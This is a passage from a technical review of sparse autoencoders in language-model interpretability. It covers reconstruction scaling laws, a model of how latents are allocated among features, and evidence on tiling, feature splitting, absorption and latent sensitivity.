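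An early check that seemed to contradict this rule is very weak evidence against it, because it compared only selected examples from each SAE. In 2024, a reader on the forum LessWrong took the 22 safety-relevant latents that Templeton and colleagues list for their narrowest SAE and looked for related ones in the list for their widest. The reader found related latents for only 7 of the 22 and took this as evidence that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. Another reader objected that a latent can exist in the SAE without being listed, and was 80% confident that a proper search would find at least some of the missing ones.

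Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, larger SAEs with a suitable L0 recover more of those features, starting with the most common. They also trained SAEs at nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features recovered at a width of 4,096 had matches in all five larger SAEs.

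The other 30% did not, which a strict ordering by frequency would not predict. Peng and colleagues also found that coverage does not always rise steadily with width. Some general concepts lost their match as the dictionary grew, then regained it in a still larger one. Across three hierarchies of concepts, one of them geographical, the two largest widths gave the best coverage at every level. These results support the idea that dictionaries cover common concepts first, but they do not establish a threshold frequency.

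Artificial data allows a stricter test, because the features and their frequencies are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 features whose frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. The SAEs they trained on these activations had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature, but recovered almost exclusively the most common features. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and three other types recovered only 7% to 9%.

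The frequencies were spread evenly on a log scale, so if each SAE recovered exactly the most common features, these shares imply a threshold of about 1 in 1,100 for TopK, or three times 1/3,200. For the other types, the threshold was roughly between 1 in 30 and 1 in 40, or 80 to 100 times 1/3,200. The constant $c$ can evidently be far from 1, and it depends on the type of SAE. The test was hard, though, because the data packed 32 features into every dimension and about 20 were active at once. When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them and the other types almost none, so rarity was not the only obstacle.

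Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, which has four times as many features as the SAEs have latents, and assumed that the SAEs learn roughly the most common quarter of the features. That may be a reasonable approximation, but the constant must be larger in this data than it was for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the rarest feature is more common than 1 divided by the number of latents, so a threshold at that frequency would require a latent for most of the features, but there are only enough latents for a quarter of them.

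## Scaling laws for reconstruction and the allocation of latents to features

Checking concepts one at a time is slow, but every training run produces a reconstruction error. This error falls so regularly with width and compute that several groups have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to predict it. These laws don't predict which features an SAE will learn. Michaud and colleagues connect reconstruction error to the features learned with a model of how an SAE divides a limited number of latents among features.

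### Error against compute

Gao and colleagues divide the mean squared error by the error from always predicting the average activation. A value of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than that constant guess. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, the lowest error within a training budget $C$ was about

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The constant 0.09 is error that no amount of compute would remove. The other term shrinks slowly. Ten times the compute removes 18% of it, and halving it takes almost 4,000 times the compute. At a budget of one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining, the formula gives an error of 0.24. If the trend continued that far, an SAE that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still have an error of 0.15.

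Anthropic fitted similar laws to a different loss, the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, so its numbers are not comparable with these. It first studied a four-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet. The loss again fell approximately as a power law in compute. As the compute budget grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, though they warn that this could change at larger budgets. If L0 stays the same, the average latent in the SAE with the lowest loss therefore fires fewer times during training as the budget grows.

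### The joint fit in width and *k*

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving, which separates the effect of width from that of training time. For GPT-4, the error at convergence was

$$L(N,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln N \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln N} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

The first exponential is the part of the error that width can reduce. In it, −0.50 sets the overall scale, and the two terms containing $\ln N$ make the error fall as a power of width:

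$$N^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)}$$

Almost all of this exponent comes from the term that multiplies $\ln k$ by $\ln N$, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. A larger $k$ also reduces the error at every width of practical interest, because the product term outweighs the positive term $0.26\ln k$ in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents.

The second exponential is the floor, the error that would remain with an infinitely wide dictionary. It does not depend on $N$ and falls slightly as $k$ grows. The table gives the formula's results for three values of $k$.

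| *k* | Width exponent | Floor | Error at *N* = 16,384 | Error at *N* = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

At a *k* of 32, making the dictionary eight times as wide divides the mean firing rate by eight but reduces the error by less than a fifth. The law holds only while *k* is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activations, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches that number. With *k* held at 32, larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly with width.

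### How far to trust the constant term

Gao and colleagues did not at first expect a constant term, but including one made both fits much better. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features. In the extreme case of unstructured noise, error would fall with width as a power law with an exponent close to zero, which looks like a constant over a limited range.

The constant terms of the compute law and the joint fit also disagree. With unlimited compute, the best SAE for a given *k* should reach the joint fit's floor for that *k*. That floor is at least 0.16 for every *k* up to 512, but the compute law levels off at 0.09. Both constants are extrapolated well below any error in the data, so neither reliably measures what an SAE can never reconstruct.

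A newer fit has the same weakness. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs with a *k* of 32 on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They varied the width, the total number of training tokens and the number of unique activations, which training could reuse. Their law for the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, is

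$$EV = 0.760 - 0.328\,N^{-0.486} - 0.440\,T^{-0.477}$$

These constants match the measurements if $N$ is in thousands of latents and $T$ is in millions of activations, with repeated activations given less weight than new ones. The ceiling of 0.760 leaves 24% of the variance unexplained at any width. The width exponent is three times the 0.163 that Gao and colleagues found at the same *k*.

Much of this difference could come from the fitting. At the largest training budget, the best explained variance was 0.653, 0.681, 0.703 and 0.720 as width doubled from about 16,000 to 128,000. A power law with an exponent of 0.163 and a floor of 11% unexplained variance fits all four values to within 0.002. An eightfold range of widths therefore cannot show whether unexplained variance falls quickly toward a high floor or slowly toward a low one.

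The floor may also have a geometric cause. *The Geometric Wall* fitted the law separately to each layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. The width exponent was smaller in the middle layers than about five sixths of the way through the model. There it was within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' value for the same relative depth in GPT-4. Layers with more strongly curved sets of activations tended to have smaller exponents. The exponents partly reflect training, because the wider SAEs in this collection had different training budgets from the narrower ones.

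A controlled test in the same work used 150 artificial manifolds, which are smooth surfaces, flat or curved, that can have many dimensions. For manifolds of seven or more dimensions, how fast error fell with width depended mainly on the number of dimensions, and the error left in the widest SAE depended mainly on curvature. SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. A sum of a few fixed directions covers a flat region, but a curved surface bends away from that region. Some of the constant term could therefore be error on curved features, and this error would keep falling very slowly in wider dictionaries.

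### Why a low error does not identify the features

Gao and colleagues give an extreme example of why reconstruction error is a poor guide to features. An infinitely wide SAE with a *k* of 1 could have a latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would show nothing about how the model combines features. Gao and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare errors across widths, because choosing *k* latents from a larger dictionary can convey more information even if the latents are no more meaningful.

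SAEs with nearly equal losses can have quite different firing rates. In some of Anthropic's runs, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%, so by the sum rule the mean firing rate rose by 40%. Anthropic cautions that the link between an SAE's loss and the usefulness of its latents is imperfect and may break down at large scale.

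Rare features have little effect on reconstruction error, as experiments that reuse training data show. Koriagin and colleagues found that SAEs with about 16,000 latents performed almost as well when trained repeatedly on 20 million unique activations as when trained on 1.28 billion. A feature that appears on one token in 10 million would occur only about twice in the smaller set, and repeating the set adds no new examples of it.

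The number of unique activations needed grew in proportion to width, from 20 million for 16,000 latents to 160 million for 128,000, or about 1,200 per latent at both widths. This matches the proportionality in the argument about learning rare concepts, but Koriagin and colleagues measured the requirement from reconstruction rather than from the features learned.

A small reconstruction error can also make the language model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The SAE had left out information that GPT-4 uses to predict text, but neither scaling law can identify that information.

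### A budget of latents

Michaud and colleagues adapted their model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which explains why neural networks' errors fall as power laws. In Brill's model, a network divides its capacity among separate groups of data, some much larger than others. Michaud and colleagues replace the capacity with latents and the groups with features.

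Let $p_i$ be the fraction of tokens on which feature $i$ is present and $n_i$ the number of latents that the SAE devotes to it. Write $L_i(n_i)$ for the average loss on that feature when it is present, including any sparsity penalty. The best SAE of width $N$ minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Each latent should therefore go wherever it reduces the total loss most.

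The simplest features are discrete, meaning they are either absent or present at one fixed strength. Without a latent, such a feature adds 1 to the loss each time it appears. One latent reconstructs it perfectly, leaving only a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, and a second latent would not reduce the loss further. Giving feature $i$ a latent lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best SAE gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and extra width only adds latents for rarer features.

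Now number the features from most to least common and suppose that their frequencies follow a power law,

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

with $\alpha$ above 0. The features without a latent contribute

$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\approx\; \int_N^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di \;=\; \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

up to a constant factor. The loss therefore falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ towards the sparsity cost of the features, which no width removes. In this model, the scaling law is a direct result of how the frequencies of features fall with rank.

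### When features can use many latents

A feature manifold can behave differently because its value varies continuously. As in the experiment with points on a circle, an SAE can divide it among more and more latents, an arrangement called tiling. Suppose that more latents always help a little, and that the loss on every feature falls as

$$L(n) = n^{-\beta}$$

At the best allocation, moving one latent from one feature to another cannot reduce the total loss, so the marginal benefit $p_i\,\beta\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be equal for all features that have latents. Solving for $n_i$ gives

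$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on the width. Common features get more latents than rare ones, and beyond some rank $D$ the formula gives less than one latent. Features past that rank go without, so $D$ is the number of features that the SAE discovers. Setting $n_D = 1$ gives $\kappa = D^\gamma$, and adding up all the latents gives

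$$N \approx D^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

**If α is below β**, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum is approximately $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. The powers of $D$ combine to leave

$$D \approx (1-\gamma)\,N = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\,N$$

The number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to dictionary width. When $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, it discovers one feature for every four latents. The total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as it does for discrete features.

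**If β is below α**, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a finite limit however many features there are. Therefore $N$ grows as $D^\gamma$, which means

$$D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

The exponent is below 1, so the number of discovered features grows more slowly than dictionary width. Most new latents tile features already discovered. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.05, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide discovers only about 126 times as many features. In this regime, which Michaud and colleagues call pathological, the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$ because the slow improvement on common manifolds dominates it.

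A smooth loss curve is compatible with either regime because its exponent is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The threshold frequency does not distinguish the regimes either. An optimal SAE gives a discrete feature a latent only if that reduces the loss at least as much as using the latent elsewhere. If the loss falls as $N^{-e}$, the benefit of one more latent falls as $N^{-(1+e)}$, and so does the threshold. Templeton and colleagues found a threshold close to one over the number of alive latents, which suggests that $e$ is near zero, but either a small $\alpha$ or a small $\beta$ could explain that.

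### 100 million latents for 3 million features

Real features may not all have the same loss curve, so Michaud and colleagues simulated a mixture in which only the most common feature is a manifold and the rest are discrete. With $\alpha$ set to 0.5 and $\beta$ far below it, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents were allocated to the single manifold.

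The allocation rule can reproduce this figure and show how it depends on $\beta$. If the manifold has $n_1$ latents and the rarest discovered feature has rank $D$, equal marginal benefits require

$$\beta\, n_1^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-1.5}, \qquad n_1 + D = 100\text{ million}$$

| β | Latents on the manifold | Features discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97 million | 2.9 million |
| 0.2 | 93 million | 6.9 million |
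| 0.5 | 39 million | 61 million |
| 1 | 1 million | 99 million |

At this width, the change between the regimes is gradual, and a large share of the latents already goes to the manifold when $\beta$ equals $\alpha$.

Tiling also means that a latent that rarely fires need not represent a rare feature. If the manifold were present on 10% of tokens and one of its 97 million latents fired each time, the average latent would fire about once in a billion tokens. In a histogram of firing rates, it would appear among latents for extremely rare concepts, although the feature it helps to represent is common.

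No real SAE could learn 97 million such latents from a few billion tokens. The model assumes unlimited data, no dead latents, and training that always finds the best allocation, so the simulation is more useful as a warning about what the loss rewards than as a prediction of what real SAEs will learn.

### How many latents a toy manifold can use

The model's predictions depend on whether real manifolds have a small $\beta$. Michaud and colleagues investigated this by training SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time, using spheres of different dimensions. They tried both ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU SAEs.

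On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling as the SAEs widened, and on the higher-dimensional spheres it was still falling at 10,000 latents. For ReLU SAEs on spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. Using 100 times as many latents therefore reduced the loss by only about 21%, but in the allocation model, such slow improvement causes latents to accumulate on a common feature.

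When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes for the space, with one latent for each direction along each axis. Sixteen latents would then be enough for an eight-dimensional feature, and any further latents could go to other features.

Distance from the centre represents how strongly a feature is active. Michaud and colleagues consider variable strength more realistic because earlier work had observed it in a language model, and they think this experiment is probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime. They are less sure about manifolds that ripple through many extra dimensions, which their spheres do not model.

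### What the model assumes about features and latents

Adding up separate losses for each feature requires strong assumptions. Each latent must respond to only one feature, and its decoder direction must lie in the space that feature occupies. The spaces of different features must also be perpendicular, so that an error on one feature cannot cancel or worsen an error on another.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not perpendicular and that feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's firings, breaks the assumption of one feature per latent. Assuming perpendicular features conflicts directly with superposition, because an activation space with a few thousand dimensions cannot contain 3 million perpendicular features. The model therefore describes the simulated SAE only if interference between features is too weak to change how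 latents are allocated to features.

The model penalizes each active latent, as in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but features that occur together must share its *k* active latents. The benefit of adding a latent for one feature then depends on which other features are present, so the total loss no longer separates into one term per feature.

### A missing 1 in the estimate of α

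To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues use the slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 from the rank–frequency curves of two Gemma Scope SAEs. They reason that if each latent corresponded to one feature, these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, their own formula for feature frequencies, $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, has a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$ on a log-log plot. The measured slopes therefore give

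$$\alpha = 0.57 - 1 = -0.43 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha = 0.74 - 1 = -0.26$$

The published estimate appears to leave out the 1.

The corrected $\alpha$ is negative, so any positive $\beta$ is larger, and the number of features discovered grows in proportion to width until the features run out. With the hollow-sphere $\beta$ of 0.05, the allocation formula gives about 46 features per 100 latents at the shallower slope and 30 at the steeper one. With the published $\alpha$ and the same $\beta$, real SAEs would be in the pathological regime, where the number of features discovered grows as about the 0.6 to 0.7 power of width.

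This is still poor evidence that real SAEs avoid the pathological regime, because a negative $\alpha$ cannot hold for infinitely many features. Their frequencies would add up to infinity, but only a limited number of features can be active on one token. The curve must therefore become steeper at lower frequencies or end.

A negative $\alpha$ also conflicts with the scaling laws. If every feature were discrete and increased the loss by the same amount when missed, a negative $\alpha$ would make each doubling of width reduce the loss by more than the previous one (1.35 times as much for $\alpha = -0.43$). The measured improvements shrink instead. At the largest budget Koriagin and colleagues used, successive doublings added 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points of explained variance. That experiment used a different language model, but Gao and colleagues also found diminishing returns.

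The simplest explanation is that the middle of the rank–frequency curve for latents differs in slope from the curve for the underlying features. Tiling could cause this difference, because thousands of latents that divide a common manifold evenly would fire at similar rates and flatten part of the curve. A shallow slope might then be a symptom of the pathological regime, even though the corrected formula appears to rule that regime out.

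Other evidence gives a wide range of values. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) uses SAE latents to search for images and measures the fraction of images in which each latent is active. Across seven sets of images, it reports rank–frequency exponents from 1.20 to 2.32. Michaud and colleagues also consider a more speculative source, the exponents at which language models' own losses fall as the models grow. Those exponents would equal $\alpha$ if a language model learned its features in order of frequency. Brill derives a value of 1 from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters.

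| Evidence | Exponent | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE with about 32,000 latents | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| SAEs of Peter and Søgaard | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Image SAEs, counted per image | 1.20 to 2.32 | 0.20 to 1.32 |
| Loss of language models against their size | 0.07 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.34 |
| Percolation theory | 2 | 1 |

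The first four rows assume one feature per latent. The image exponents are hard to compare with the others because a latent that fires on many parts of an image counts only once. None of these values directly measures feature frequencies in a language model.

### Signs of tiling in real SAEs

Michaud and colleagues leave open which regime real SAEs are in, because they do not know the true frequencies of features, which determine $\alpha$, or the shapes of real feature manifolds, which determine $\beta$.

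In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) have since looked for tiling in Llama-3.1-8B. They first identified manifolds for concepts such as colours, temperatures, years and days of the week. For each of five types of SAE, they then added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the remaining error on a manifold. Reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, then levelled off.

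Individual latents often covered part of a manifold. On the manifold for years, some latents fired on every year with a particular last digit, while others responded to the decade. Real SAEs therefore seem to spread manifolds over more latents than a compact set of axes would need. But Bhalla and colleagues report only an average over SAEs. They do not report how the number of latents per manifold grows with width, so their results do not give a value for $\beta$.

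The number may also depend on L0. In an artificial test with 512 latents and sparse mixtures of known manifolds, a compact group of latents represented each manifold best when *k* was about 4. At higher *k*, many redundant latents fired for each point. Estimates of $\beta$ from SAEs with different L0 values may therefore disagree even if the manifolds are the same.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for latents with almost identical decoder directions, which should be common if many latents tile a manifold with few dimensions. In Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they did not find a large share of such latents. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97. In the one SAE where they examined these pairs, the neighbour was always dead, never firing in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire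 responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold in these cases before the sparsity penalty made one latent of each pair stop firing.

The lack of close neighbours is only weak evidence against tiling. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity failed to group latents by manifold, since latents for adjacent regions need not point in similar directions. Grouping latents by how often they fire together worked much better. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE that Michaud and colleagues trained on an image model, but some of those latents may be duplicates rather than a sign of tiling, since an L1 penalty does little to discourage duplicates.

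## What the added latents represent

Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary can represent concepts that had no latent before. Others can replace a broader latent with several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In feature absorption, the broader latent remains but stops firing on certain cases, and a more specific latent fires on them instead. All three add latents with low firing rates, but only latents for new concepts extend what the dictionary covers.

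### How each outcome changes firing rates

Suppose a latent in a narrow dictionary fires on 0.1% of tokens, or 1,000 in a million. The concept it represents has four kinds, which never occur on the same token and account for 400, 300, 200 and 100 of those 1,000 tokens. The table shows what could happen in a wider dictionary.

| Outcome | Old latent | New latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, rarer concept gets a latent | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.101% |
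| The old latent splits completely | Gone | 0.04%, 0.03%, 0.02%, 0.01% | 0.1% |
| The four kinds get latents and the old latent stays intact | 0.1% | 0.04%, 0.03%, 0.02%, 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Latents for the two rarest kinds absorb their cases | 0.07% | 0.02%, 0.01% | 0.1% |

A complete split divides up the old latent's firings without adding any. If the old latent stays intact, two latents fire on each of the 1,000 tokens instead of one, and with L0 fixed, other latents must fire less. Absorption adds no firings either. In this example it moves the old latent only 0.15 to the left on the log axis, but the shift would be a full unit if latents for the three most common kinds had absorbed their cases instead.

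### San Francisco and earthquakes

Templeton and colleagues compared latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The single San Francisco latent in the SAE with 1 million latents splits into two in the SAE with 4 million and into eleven more specific ones in the SAE with 34 million. The two wider SAEs also have a group of earthquake latents, but none of the nearest latents in the narrowest SAE seems related to earthquakes.

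The San Francisco latent split about as fast as the dictionary grew, with the number of alive latents rising to 2.7 times and then 11 times its original value. If every latent had split at this rate, almost none would have been left for new concepts, but the earthquake latents suggest that some were. Templeton and colleagues chose this region as an illustration, so it cannot show how common either outcome is. They also give no firing rates for these latents. The eleven San Francisco latents may divide the old one's tokens, but they may also overlap or fire on text that the old latent missed.

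### Sorting a whole dictionary by stitching

Estimating how common each outcome is requires a method that covers every latent. Bussmann and Leask proposed one in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), using the eight GPT-2 Small SAEs that Leask and colleagues later studied in more detail. They call a latent in a larger SAE novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every decoder direction in a smaller SAE. The other latents are reconstruction latents, which re-express something the smaller SAE already represents.

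Bussmann and Leask checked this rule by adding latents, one at a time, from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Adding a latent should lower the smaller SAE's reconstruction error if the latent carries new information, but raise the error if it duplicates an existing latent, because the SAE then adds nearly the same direction twice.

| Type of latent | Lowers the error | Raises the error | Total |
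|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The rule and the error test agree for 80% of the latents. Most of the disagreement comes from reconstruction latents that lower the error. Some of these may carry extra detail, while others may just offset the shrinking effect of the L1 penalty.

One novel latent fires on "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller SAE concern certainty, protection, and suggesting or noting something, and none has a cosine similarity above about 0.35 with it. The smaller SAE also reconstructs the activations unusually badly when this latent fires. Adding all 657 novel latents lowers the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

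Novel latents make up 43% of the larger dictionary in this pair. Bussmann and Leask give an overall figure of about 35%, and the other 65% are either identical to old latents or split from them. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size and found close counterparts for 94% of latents, so 6% count as novel even when the dictionary is no wider.

The shares of novel and reconstruction latents also depend on the cosine similarity threshold that separates them. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. If a specific latent's direction is the sum of a general direction and an equally long perpendicular one, its cosine similarity with the general direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so it just qualifies as a reconstruction latent at the 0.7 threshold. If the perpendicular part were slightly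 longer, the latent would count as novel, although it came from a split.

In the comments on their post, Bussmann and Leask describe an easily recognised split, in which a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE becomes latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The weekday direction is close to the average of the individual days' directions. They also found latents that fire on several days, so the rates of the single-day latents need not add up to the weekday latent's rate. Because models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, this split could also be tiling.

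### Latents that combine older ones

Some reconstruction latents are similar to several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues interpret these as compositions of the old latents, like the blue-square latent in their example of colours and shapes. Composition lowers the firing rates of the old latents. If "blue" and "square" each fire on 0.1% of tokens and occur together on 0.02%, a latent for the combination can reduce each of their rates to 0.08%. The summed firing rate, including the new latent, falls from 0.2% to 0.18% because one latent now fires on the tokens where two used to.

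To look for compositions, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in the larger dictionary. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

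The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could be information specific to each latent, or detail that a larger meta-SAE would capture. The decomposition doesn't prove that the model lacks a feature for Einstein, because such a feature could have its own direction that partly overlaps with the directions for scientists and Germany.

Compositions could inflate the count of novel latents. A sum of four equally long perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of them, well below the threshold, so it would be counted as novel. But adding a pure composition to an SAE that already represents its parts should raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised it. Pure compositions must therefore be uncommon among the novel latents in that pair of SAEs, though they may be more common in much wider dictionaries.

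### Absorption leaves gaps in general latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". Another latent fires on "short" instead. It is only weakly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent normally would, so it supplies a similar amount of that information. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but had no such effect after they removed the latent's component along the "starts with S" direction.

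The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for what is specific to "short", and suppose they are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE can reconstruct $p + s$ by firing one latent for each direction, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent instead has the direction $p + s$, it can fire alone and give the same reconstruction at a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

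Chanin and colleagues produced absorption by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present. Its firing rate therefore fell from 25% to 20%, and L0 from 0.40 to 0.35, although every feature was as common as before.

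To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to recognise a word's first letter from the activations. They counted a case of absorption when the probe was right, none of the SAE's latents for that letter fired, and one other latent clearly supplied the information. Absorption was more common in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more common at low L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate because it misses cases in which the general latent fires weakly or several specific latents together supply the information.

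In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to include partial absorption and applied it to seven types of SAE with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption became clearly worse with width in six of the seven types. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, so insufficient training of the wider ones could explain part of the trend.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of absorption appearing as width grows, using SAEs trained on a small language model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own latent.

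An absorption rate can understate how much a latent's firing rate falls, because the first-letter test is based on a list of words, while a firing rate counts every occurrence in running text. Suppose 1,000 words start with S and their frequencies follow Zipf's law. If latents for the 100 most common words absorb those words, the general "starts with S" latent still fires on 90% of the words but loses 69% of its firings.

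### When a low rate does not mean a rare concept

A latent's firing rate depends on three things: the frequency $f$ of its concept, the fraction $r$ of the concept's occurrences on which it fires, and the fraction $q$ of its firings that are on the concept. The rate is

$$p = \frac{f\,r}{q}$$

A latent that fires 0.01% of the time, and only on one concept, could represent a concept with that same frequency and detect every occurrence. It could also represent a concept ten times as common and miss 90% of the occurrences. As with tiling, a histogram of firing rates cannot show whether the concept is rare.

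The fraction $r$ is hard to measure without a complete list of a concept's occurrences. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated a similar quantity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 examples of text on which a latent fires and asked for similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires. In a blind check, human raters judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples.

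In Gemma Scope SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million, so the share of similar texts that a latent misses roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same trend after adjusting for firing rates, and also in the seven types of SAE from *SAEBench*.

Gaps of this size explain very little of the fall in firing rates. If $r$ fell from 0.93 to 0.86 and nothing else changed, the firing rate would fall by 8%. Over the same range of widths, the mean rate at a fixed L0 falls 16-fold.

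The test could miss larger gaps, however, because it scores each latent against that latent's own examples. If a latent once fired on all female names but now fires only on rare ones, its examples might be rare names, and it could still score well. The test also left out latents that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, so the sensitivity of the rarest latents is unknown. It then excluded latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 51% of the remaining latents at the narrowest width and 79% at the widest.

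The number of active latents may matter more than width. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, and measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. The table gives the averages for latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the lowest frequency range they tested.

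| What varies | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Width made almost no difference to sensitivity, though the widths tested span only a fourfold range. On Gemma 2 9B with *k* at 64, sensitivity fell from 0.672 at a width of 16,384 to 0.647 at 65,536.

The effect of *k* conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity rises with L0. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues average the activations over a whole text before applying the SAE, while Tian and colleagues look for firings on individual tokens.

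### Nested dictionaries keep general latents intact

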